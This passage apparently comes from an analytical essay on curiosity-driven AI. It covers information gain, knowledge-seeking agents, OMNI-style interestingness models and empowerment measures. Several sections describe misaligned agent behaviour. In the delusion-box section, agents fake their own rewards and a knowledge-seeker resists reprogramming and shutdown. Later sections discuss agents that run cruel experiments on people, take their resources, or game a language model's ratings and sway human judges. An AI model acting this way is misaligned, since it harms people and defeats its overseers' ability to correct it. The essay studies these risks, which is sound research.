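Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can measure learning correctly in every environment. The errors in their formula come from events that affect what happens next. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps a model predict where it will be in a moment, and the reward counts this as learning even if the model learns nothing about how balls move.

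The formula works better when each observation is a separate experiment whose result doesn't depend on the one before. The reward then approaches the true amount of learning as the record gets longer. The researchers tested this on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs. With reliable feedback, an agent rewarded for surprise did nearly as well as possible. When one unknown colour made the feedback unreliable, the same agent did worse than one that guessed at random, while an agent given the new reward still did well.

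Within a single month, the free resident fits the easier case, because her activity each day depends on her favourite, not on what she did the day before. A conversation doesn't fit, because what someone says depends on what they just heard. An agent using this reward with real people could therefore mistake the ordinary flow of a conversation for learning.

Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that a prompt can hold only so much and that predictions improve less and less as it gets longer. An agent that learned about people only from its prompt might lose interest in them because the prompt was full, even if they were still changing.

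## Rewarding information: the ideal knowledge-seeking agent

A fall in prediction error is an indirect sign that an agent has learned something. Information gain measures learning more directly, by comparing what the agent believed before an observation with what it believes afterwards. Theorists have used it to define an ideal curious agent, which has unlimited computing power and no goal except to learn how its world works. Nobody can build this agent exactly, but it shows how curiosity would make an agent behave if noise were no longer a problem.

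### How far an observation changes beliefs

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its world and a probability for each. After every observation it updates them by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that made the observation likely. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, measure the change with a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

information gain = Σ w_after × log₂ (w_after / w_before)

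Here w_before and w_after are the probabilities of a hypothesis before and after the observation, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

On the first Monday, an agent watching the resident under a timetable gives each of the four possible Monday activities a probability of 0.25. It sees gardening, so that probability rises to 1, and the gain is log₂ (1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. The free resident's first day is less conclusive. If she gardens, the probability that gardening is her favourite rises from 0.25 to 0.7, and the probability of each alternative falls to 0.1:

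0.7 × log₂ (0.7 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64 bits

Her gardening carries 2 bits of surprise, of which 0.64 are information about her and 1.36 are noise. A day of static also carries 2 bits of surprise, but it doesn't change any beliefs, so the information gain is zero.

The gains from separate observations don't always add up to the gain from all of them together. Suppose some evidence raises an agent's confidence in one of two theories from 50 to 90 per cent, and later evidence brings it back to 50. The formula gives 0.53 bits for the first change and 0.74 for the second, although the agent has ended up where it started. Sun and colleagues show that only expected gains, which the agent calculates when planning ahead, add up correctly. An agent that plans this way can't aim for such swings, because if it could predict which way its beliefs would move, it would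 already have moved them.

### An agent with no other goal

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher and tries to explore its whole world as well as possible. It is related to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises reward from outside. The knowledge-seeking agent treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis. Simpler hypotheses start with a higher probability. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so a hypothesis whose program is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. The agent then compares every plan up to some horizon, taking into account how its beliefs would change along the way, and follows the one from which it expects to gain the most knowledge.

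The 2011 agent in effect looked for observations it considered improbable. This strategy works in a world without randomness, where every observation the agent was unsure of rules out some hypotheses. In a random world, the agent has the noisy television problem again. Orseau said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013) that the agent might stare at a detuned screen forever.

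Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain and including random environments among the agent's hypotheses. Once the agent is confident that a screen shows random dots, for example, more dots don't change its beliefs. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested the difference in a small simulated maze with a source of noise next to the starting point. Two agents that looked for improbable observations stayed to watch the noise, while the one rewarded for information gain explored the maze.

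*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) summarises proofs that, in any computable world without randomness, both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible by their own measure. The agent rewarded for information gain also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, whereas a standard Bayesian reward-seeker is only guaranteed to learn the value of what it does. The paper also shows that a program can approximate the ideal agent's choices as closely as desired, but only by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on an answer, with no way to tell whether the latest guess is final.

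### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own observations may find it easier to fake success than to achieve it. Ring and Orseau model this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can also give the box a program that changes the next observation before it reaches the agent.

Ring and Orseau consider how four ideal agents would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would program it to show the highest possible reward at every step. One with a goal would feed itself observations in which it had reached the goal, and one rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker would have little use for the box. It would learn nothing from observations it had programmed itself, and they would block real ones it could learn from.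 Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions informally and don't claim to have proved them. They suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI.

This is an advantage over the other designs, since a knowledge-seeker has to stay in contact with the world and therefore with the people in it. But Ring and Orseau also expect it to protect itself. An agent that someone has reprogrammed or destroyed can't go on choosing informative actions, so the knowledge-seeker has a reason to prevent both, and to resist people who want to switch it off.

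### Fourteen bits now or more later

The timetable supplies all of its 14 bits in the first week. The free resident supplies 2 bits in the first month and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, in each later one, so her total after n months is 2 + (n − 1) × 1.58:

| Time spent watching | Resident under a timetable | Free resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 months | 14 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 8 months | 14 bits | 13.1 bits |
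| 9 months | 14 bits | 14.7 bits |

The free resident doesn't overtake the timetable until the ninth month, so an agent that had to choose between them would choose her only if it were patient. Sun and colleagues describe impatience as a discount on later information, which can represent the risk that the agent will have to leave. If information loses 1 per cent of its value with each day of delay, the timetable is worth about 13.6 bits to the agent and the free resident is worth at most 6.5, however long she lives. If it loses only 0.1 per cent a day, the timetable is worth 14 bits and an endless series of new favourites is worth more than 50.

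An agent with power over a resident would learn nothing by imposing a timetable it had written itself. It could still learn by imposing a timetable somebody else had written, and an impatient agent would learn more that way than by letting her choose.

The free resident's 1.58 bits also depend on how the agent divides the world into facts and noise. The calculation treats every possible sequence of favourites as a separate hypothesis. The agent could instead hold the single hypothesis that she picks a new favourite at random every 30 days. Each change would then be noise, and she would give the agent no information.

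The same choice determines whether the device with the hidden seed attracts the agent. The device is less rewarding under information gain than under compression progress, because a day's output reveals at most the 128 bits of the seed, whereas compressing that output saved 9,872 bits. But if each seed counts as a fact about the world, the device still supplies 3,840 bits a month. If the seeds count as noise, the device supplies nothing, but then her random changes of favourite supply nothing either. Real people change for reasons, which would give the agent more to discover than a random draw does.

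### When there is nothing left to learn

Aslanides's experiments show what a knowledge-seeking agent does once it has satisfied its curiosity. In one version, the agent knew that exactly one square of the maze held a reward dispenser, but not which one. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was equally worthless to it and it wandered at random. On average it had visited about 77 per cent of the maze after 200 steps. In another version, the agent treated the contents of each square as independent of the others. It therefore still had the other squares to learn about after finding the dispenser, and it visited almost 99 per cent of the maze.

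So an agent would stay interested in people as long as it had open questions about them. Designers could give it more questions, but the total may still be finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* notes that an agent with no time limit needs either a discount on later information or starting beliefs with finite entropy, because otherwise the total information it expects to gain can be infinite. Finite entropy limits that total. An agent that began with 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the free resident could not expect to learn 1.58 bits a month for more than about 52 years.

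After that, the agent would have no reason to harm her and no reason to keep her alive or free. If she was using something that could help answer its remaining questions, such as land or electricity, the agent would have a reason to take it. People in general would remain a source of new information for much longer than one simple resident, since there are billions of them and they keep having children and inventing things. But much of what an agent learned about one person would also apply to the next, so it would probably learn far less from the billionth than from the first.

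### A reason to experiment

An agent can't answer every question about people by watching them. Suppose that on every sunny day the free resident gardens and a neighbour visits. She may garden because of the sun or because of the visit. If the two explanations are equally likely and both predict exactly what the agent sees, it can watch for years without learning which is right. If it turns the neighbour away on one sunny day, it finds out and gains 1 bit of information.

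The formula therefore rewards interference whenever an experiment would separate hypotheses that observation can't. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action as the information the agent expects from its result, with no deduction for the effect on anyone else. The agent could ask her instead, but people don't always know why they do things or tell the truth about it, and an experiment could check her answer.

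Some of the most informative experiments would be cruel. An agent that had only seen people living freely would know little about how they behave when they are hungry, frightened or locked up. Even if it wrote a gardener's timetable itself, it could learn a lot from whether she obeyed it, resisted or lost her love of gardening. The incentive could also favour freedom, since an agent that had only seen prisoners would have a reason to release some of them. In both cases the agent gains from changing how people live, and once it knows the result it has no reason to continue the experiment.

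A patient knowledge-seeker would have one reason not to kill or damage people in experiments, because doing so destroys whatever they could still have taught it. This reason is weaker for people who resemble many others than for those who are rare and poorly understood, just as biologists who find fruit flies fascinating seldom worry about using up a few hundred of them.

### Trying everything

Thorough exploration can also destroy the agent doing it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for a class of agents that pursue external reward. These agents are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any computable environment, their expected reward eventually approaches the best that any policy could get from the same position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard because no policy could do better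 from there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacity, because an agent that can't find any way to destroy itself in the real world has lost most of its power to act.

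The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has tried some plan 50 times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is another computable world that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the 51st attempt would lead to heaven. The agent can't tell which world it is in and has to do well in both, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37 per cent, and of surviving 1,000 about 1 in 23,000.

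One of the researchers had a similar worry as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

The theorem applies to any event detectable from the agent's record of actions and observations, including the death of the people around the agent. Either they would die, or the agent would lose its opportunities to kill them. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this would take, and such an agent may try its most dangerous plans only at very long intervals.

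The theorem doesn't cover the pure knowledge-seeker. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps it could never escape from, presumably because it would have little to learn inside one. This protects the agent, but it protects people only if harming them would also trap the agent. The theorem does cover some agents that explore in the same way as a knowledge-seeker, such as Inq, which explores more often the more it expects to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq as an agent that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". AIXI isn't covered, because it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk and stop exploring.

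Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let a mentor, who could be a human, choose the next action. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The method is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and a human mentor's role is temporary, since the probability that Mentee defers falls towards zero as it learns.

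### Do language model agents investigate?

Current AI agents built on large language models are far from this ideal. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents don't explore out of curiosity. While an agent is working, its language model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next word. Raising the randomness, generating many answers or looking up documents changes the function's inputs or outputs, but not the function itself.

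They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions for what it is likely to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after the text in its prompt is gone. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that only samples thinks of many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart, as the ideal knowledge-seeking agent would.

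By this standard, the perplexity bonus in *CDE* doesn't make a model curious, because it measures how unusual the model's own words are rather than anything about the world. Storing notes on past failures isn't enough either, if the agent doesn't use them to choose what to find out next. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's learning from its prompt can meet the first two conditions, but they argue that it doesn't make the model choose informative actions, and that the learning is lost once the prompt is gone.

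They propose a test for the third condition. The tester gives the agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and sees whether it prefers the most informative one, then switches off its reward for learning and checks that the preference disappears. They also describe a few existing systems that come close. AutoDiscovery, for example, records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards large changes in belief. People supply the data, so the system can't experiment on anyone. An agent that worked among people and passed the test would have the knowledge-seeker's reason to experiment on them, unless its other rewards or rules prevented it.

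## Asking a language model what is interesting

A bit about the position of a fork adds as much to information gain as a bit about the cause of a disease. Learning progress has the same weakness. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is slightly new and learnable, so the agent can always make more progress and may never do anything else.

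The problem is worst in open-ended learning, a field whose researchers want programs to keep inventing and mastering new tasks indefinitely, as evolution and human culture seem to do. Such a program has infinitely many tasks to choose from. Researchers had tried many formulas for novelty and diversity, but Zhang and colleagues argue that programs kept satisfying the formulas without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a program rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. Lintunen proposes a score for how many different skills an agent has, but a person has to supply the rule for how similar two skills are, including whether fetching three logs is a different skill from fetching two.

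Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped trying to write a definition. They quote the American judge Potter Stewart, who said he knew obscenity when he saw it. Large language models learn from large amounts of human writing, in which people often mention what interests and bores them. Such a model might therefore recognise an interesting task even though nobody can define what makes a task interesting.

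### A filter on learning progress

OMNI chooses which task an agent will practise next. It keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate at each task, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. The gap between them measures learning progress, and OMNI picks tasks with a larger gap more often. A language model then reads a list of what the agent can already do and labels the other tasks interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent practises it about once for every thousand times it practises an interesting task with the same learning progress.

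The researchers tried this in three simulated worlds:

- *Crafter* is a two-dimensional version of the building game *Minecraft*. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of its tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which asked for the same things in larger numbers, and 1,023 impossible ones.
- *BabyAI* is a grid of small rooms where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". It had 1,364 kinds of task.
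- *AI2-THOR* is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. Here the language model GPT-4 thought up the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| How the program chose tasks | *Crafter*, interesting tasks | *Crafter*, all tasks | *BabyAI* | Kitchen |
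|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and a language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The filter even helped with the boring tasks, probably because an agent that can make a pickaxe has little trouble making several. But the experiments hardly tested the model's judgment of what is interesting. In *Crafter* it mostly had to recognize that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most of these were too hard. GPT-4's suggestions may have worked better because they were manageable rather than because they were interesting.

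### New worlds written in code

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model invents the world as well as the task. The model reads a few related tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, proposes a new one, and writes the code for a simulated world and its rewards. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it seems dull. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task. If the robot fails, the model revises the task and the robot tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

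In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model therefore proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the model left the box out of later platform tasks. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one. In a longer run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that the robot could learn every task. Over 200 rounds, the tasks progressed from three starting tasks without moving objects to ball games, deliveries, levers and moving platforms.

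When Faldor and colleagues removed the requests for interesting tasks, the tasks became less varied. They also counted the tasks that were new, solved and interesting, and the count kept rising for as long as they could run the program. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the count can't show that people would have agreed.

The method has since spread from games to research. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) lists models of interestingness alongside self-improving agents and automated science systems. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, reports that AI systems now usually use a language model to decide whether a result is interesting. Some mathematical systems of 2026 use a panel of critic agents. Others still rely on a single criterion, such as whether a short statement has a long proof, or whether the system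 can only just prove the theorem.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt it will take an AI very far. It picks what a human would want to learn next, whereas an AI with different knowledge and a different way of learning might gain more from something else. A language model also can't inspect itself to tell what it is about to understand. They prefer to predict compression progress. Their objection concerns AI systems meant to improve without human help, but OMNI's reliance on human taste is its main attraction for someone who hopes an AI will take an interest in people.

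### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of things, such as designs, papers or ways of playing a game, and the observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

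- Novelty: for every t and every later T, some item T′ after T has L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose a student has read a laboratory's first ten papers and tries to predict later ones. The student's expected error is 5 for the twelfth paper and 8 for the twentieth, so the later paper is harder to predict. After the student has read fifteen papers, the expected error for the twentieth falls to 6, so the reading helped. The laboratory is open-ended for this student if later papers continue to be harder to predict and reading more papers continues to reduce the error.

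A noisy television fails the test because, once the observer knows that every picture is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the pictures may stay novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether something is novel and learnable can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand them but find nothing new. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, eventually plays so strangely that an average player stops learning from it, while an observer who already knew perfect play would never find its play novel.

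In the definition, the observer decides what is interesting by choosing how to measure error. For example, a student ignores the font of a paper and studies its method, so only errors about the method count. An engineer therefore can't use the definition to determine what is interesting, and Hughes and colleagues suggest language models as one way to make that judgment.

Of the four sources, only the free resident passes. Static, the clock and the fixed timetable all fail on novelty. If the agent knows that the resident's favourite activity is gardening, its expected error is about 1.36 bits a day for this month, 1.90 for next month and 1.99 for the month after, approaching 2 after that. Watching her for longer also slightly improves later predictions. But she only rotates among four activities, so she passes only because the definition sets no minimum for novelty. As before, the result is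 the same whether she or an authority chooses.

Open-ended training can also run out of novelty. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

For safety, Hughes and colleagues want human observers to take priority, because people can't supervise a system whose output they no longer understand. A curious AI would reverse the roles, with people producing the novelty and the AI observing it. People would not be open-ended to an AI that understood them as well as a perfect player understands Go.

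### Which theorems are worth having?

Mathematics is a hard test of the ability to judge what is interesting, because a computer can list true statements forever and nearly all of them are pointless. AI systems have become very good at proving things. Gangloff recounts that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Claude took eleven days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But both systems had a fixed goal, while mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which concepts to define.

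In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat tried to automate that choice with AM, a program that explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. A later program, HR, used a handful of simple scores instead. One was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build a concept, so a two-step concept scored 0.5 and a ten-step concept scored 0.1. In both programs, the programmers decided what counted as interesting.

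In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a computer search for the interestingness score. Their program builds a theory from a few starting concepts, using nine rules for making new concepts and four for making conjectures. A theorem prover then checks the conjectures. For example, the program can take "x times z equals y" and apply the rule "there exists" to z. This gives "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.

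Most concepts made this way lead nowhere, so the program needs a score to tell it which ones to build on. The score is itself a short program. It takes a concept and the theory so far, and returns a number based on features such as how many examples fit the concept. The search for a good score works like breeding:

1. A language model reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes variations on them.
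2. Each new scoring program guides several attempts to build a theory.
3. It earns a point whenever an attempt reaches an item on a list of known mathematics. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.
4. The best programs become models for the next round, and the search runs for 64 rounds.

In the full version, called EvoAbstract, a language model also picks out useful pieces of successful programs every eight rounds and saves them for reuse. The table shows the average number of items on the list that the theory-builder found in a 60-second attempt.

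| What guided the choice of concepts | Starting from zero, counting and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | In a number system with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's best score, which favours concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of 64 scores that GPT-4o wrote without a search | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Search without saved pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
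| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

GPT-4o was presumably trained on a great deal of writing about mathematics, but its formulas for scoring how interesting a concept is did little better than chance. They often gave high scores to early concepts that led away from those in textbooks. The searches did much better because they could test each formula. Using the scoring formulas they found, the theory-builder got from counting to addition, multiplication and divisibility, and from basic arithmetic to powers and prime numbers.

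The best scores still gave some odd ratings. One rated equality far too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. The theory-builder found few of the textbook's conjectures. When it did reach prime numbers, which lead to much of number theory, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it did little with the primes. Saving pieces of programs for reuse sped up the search at first but later made the new programs too similar. Because the points came from lists of known mathematics, the experiment can't show whether a score would rate a valuable new idea highly.

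Gangloff tried to predict which theorems mathematicians single out. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, marks some theorems as main results, and others appear on lists of important theorems or have names. Gangloff had a language model rate how significant each theorem was from its statement, and separately used a simple formula that weighed 15 features, such as the length of the proof and how many areas of mathematics it drew on. Given a main result and a theorem that wasn't one, the language model ranked the main result higher 76 per cent of the time, the formula 78 per cent, and the two together 81 per cent.

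Mathematicians largely shared the same tastes. A single set of weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the formula's predictive power for each of the three kinds of choice. The language model did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so it wasn't just remembering famous results.

It did much worse at the finer choices an explorer has to make. Gangloff mixed real theorems with close variants, some weaker and some more general, and the language model put the real one first in only 45 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent expected by chance. With definitions, it ranked the important one higher only 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it later helps them do, which nobody can tell from the definition alone.

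Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared the tastes of language models and people more directly. They asked 63 people and 12 models to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average interest ratings followed the human averages fairly well. But people often found a hard problem dull or an easy one interesting, whereas the reasoning models' interest ratings almost duplicated their difficulty ratings.

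The models' ratings also lacked much of the variety in human taste. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between sets of ratings on a 100-point scale. Ratings from two random halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while GPT-5's ratings were 21.2 points from the human ones. Well-chosen combinations of models reduced the gap to about 9 points, so an engineer who wants to represent human taste should probably use several models. An AI that relied on only one might see little value in a way of life that only a minority of people find interesting.

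### Borrowed taste

Unlike the formulas, a language model can take account of why people act as they do. The formulas give the same result for the neighbour who gardens every day out of love and a resident who does it under orders, because their records are identical. A language model given a description of both lives would identify the second resident as a prisoner.

A language model might well find a prisoner more interesting than a free person. Novels and newspapers are full of murder, war, betrayal and escape, and a model that learns what interests people from their writing will probably learn that trouble makes a better story than contentment. Readers who enjoy a murder mystery don't want a murder next door, but asking a model what is interesting doesn't separate what people like to read about from what they want in their lives. An AI with power over a peaceful town could conclude that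 a feud would make it more interesting. The experiments with OMNI can't show how likely this is, because the simulated kitchens had no people living in them.

Strong optimisation would make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to show its flaws once a system optimises directly for its ratings. In OMNI the language model only filters tasks. If its ratings were an agent's main reward, the agent could look for the easiest way to get high ones, such as staging dramatic events or describing dull ones in exciting language. Zhang and colleagues propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgements. That should help as long as people notice the flaws and the agent can't influence their judgements, but a powerful agent might be able to influence them.

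Human writing also praises freedom and condemns slavery, and a language model learns that from it. An AI guided by such a model might protect people's freedom, but because of a human value it had absorbed rather than curiosity. It might protect the freedom even of people it found boring, and it would not need to keep learning from them. An engineer who trusted the model's judgement that far could ask it whether people are free instead of asking what is interesting.

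## Measuring a person's options: assistants that maximise empowerment

An AI can't protect people's freedom unless it can tell how much they have. The Interesting World hypothesis is that a curious AI would want to widen people's possibility space, the range of actions and futures open to them, but none of the definitions of curiosity measures that range. Economists and robotics researchers have tried to measure it directly, and several groups have trained AI assistants to increase it.

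### Counting options

Economists often describe a person's freedom of choice by an opportunity set, a list of options from which the person can pick one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank such sets by the freedom they offer, and proposed three axioms:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
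3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options. By the first axiom, a train alone and a bicycle alone offer the same freedom. Adding a car to both preserves the tie, by the third axiom, so a train and a car offer as much freedom as a bicycle and a car. Repeating this step with other options shows that all sets of the same size tie. By the second axiom, a train and a car offer more freedom than a train alone. Adding a bicycle to both shows that three options offer more than two, and repeating this shows that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

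Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive". Suppose ten nearly identical trains leave for the same town at one-minute intervals. Someone who can take any of them has five times as many options as someone who can choose between a train and a bicycle, though most people would say the second traveller has more choice. The problem comes from the third axiom. Because a red train alone ties with a bicycle alone, the axiom requires the two sets to tie after a blue train is added to each. But the blue train adds hardly anything to the red one, while adding it to the bicycle gives the traveller a choice between two ways to travel.

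One fix is to measure how diverse the options are. The ten trains might then count as one option, and the train and the bicycle as two. But someone has to decide how similar two options are, and a commuter with a tight connection may care a lot about a one-minute difference.

Another repair is to weigh options by their value. In the simplest version, a set is worth as much as its best option, so the neighbour who loves gardening would lose nothing if an authority banned everything else. A less drastic version counts only the options a reasonable person might want, which requires a list of reasonable preferences. Ryan (2012), in lecture slides on freedom rankings, calls this kind of input "exogenous auxiliary information", meaning it comes from outside the set of options.

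Counting options doesn't work when they vary continuously, as when someone can spend a budget on any mixture of food and clothes. Pattanaik and Xu showed in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (2000) that in such cases different sets of axioms lead to different types of ranking for sets of options.

The economists' approach also takes the opportunity set as given. Ryan notes that it therefore ignores "negative freedoms", which concern interference by other people. An AI with power over someone could change the set, so its designers would need a measure that connects a person's actions to their consequences.

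### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed such a measure for robots and animals. They observed that a player of the board game Othello does better on average with more moves available, and that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as money does a person. But counting actions isn't enough, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore measured how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it later observes:

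empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later state. H(S) is the entropy of that state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. The difference, called mutual information, is the amount of information, in bits, that the later state carries about the action. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take across all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

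The free resident's four activities lead to four distinguishable results. The maximum comes from giving each a probability of 0.25, which makes H(S) 2 bits. Knowing her choice removes all uncertainty about the result, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Under the compulsory timetable, the day's activity is the same whatever the resident tries to do, so both terms are zero and so is her empowerment. If the resident has to obey a four-sided die, H(S) is again 2 bits, but knowing what she wanted to do doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

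| Person | Daily unpredictability to someone who knows the pattern | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Free resident | About 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| Neighbour who gardens every day by choice | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Resident under a timetable | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Resident who has to obey a die | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Unlike the formulas for curiosity, empowerment distinguishes the neighbour who gardens out of love from the resident who gardens under orders. It also falls when control is unreliable. Someone with a working lamp switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, but if the switch does the opposite of what they want one time in ten, they have about 0.53 bits.

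An AI rewarded for people's empowerment would have a reason to leave them options even if it had nothing more to learn from them. Its designers would be rewarding it directly for preserving those options, rather than relying on its curiosity to do so.

### What counts as a different result

Whether two actions have different results depends on how someone describes the results. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if only the visible page counts, but different if the reader's view and feel of the moving hand count too.

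The ten trains raise the same problem. If the state records only which town the traveller reaches, the choice of train is worth 0 bits. If it records the exact train, the choice is worth log₂ 10 bits, about 3.3. The choice between a train and a bicycle is worth only 1 bit. Empowerment is a sensible measure here only if someone has already decided to treat the trains as alike and the bicycle as different.

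Empowerment also depends on the period over which it is measured. The free resident can fill a week in 16,384 ways, so her empowerment over the week is 14 bits if the state is a full record of it, but 2 bits if the state is only what she does on Sunday.

Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself can sense. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives it. This rule suits a robot that measures its own empowerment, but an assistant that measures a person's empowerment needs a description of the person's world, which the assistant or its designers have to choose.

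### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Many assistants try to infer what a person wants, and they can get it wrong. An assistant that gives people more control over their surroundings may help them without knowing their goals.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person. The person walked towards a goal that the assistant couldn't see, and the assistant could move the blocks. To estimate the person's empowerment, it simulated 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The rival method guessed the goal from the person's movements. These are the results for a person in the middle of the grid with a block on each side:

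| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The guessing assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant was slower but avoided this deadlock.

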